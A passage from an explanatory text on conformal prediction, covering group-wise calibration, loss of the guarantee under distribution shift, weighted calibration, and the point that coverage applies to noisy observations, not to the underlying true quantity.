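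Calibrating groups separately requires defining them in advance and having enough cases in each. Ho and colleagues explain that exact coverage for every possible input cannot be achieved, because each input would be its own group. They let $q$ vary smoothly with each atom's surroundings, which matched the actual errors better but gave up the formal guarantee.

The guarantee also fails when new cases differ systematically from the calibration cases. Calibrating the kernel with the wrong period on the four observed years would hardly change its intervals, because its errors in those years are almost normal. Two years later, those intervals would contain only about half of the new measurements. One repair is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but this cannot help if there are none. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets (2022)* uses such weights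 in a search for the best input, where the algorithm's own choices shift the data.

Finally, conformal prediction covers observations, not the quantities behind them. The engineer would need at least 19 calibration measurements to reach 95% coverage. The method would then correct an interval for the next measurement, but not the interval for the alloy's true strength, which the engineer needs for the safety limit and can only measure with noise.
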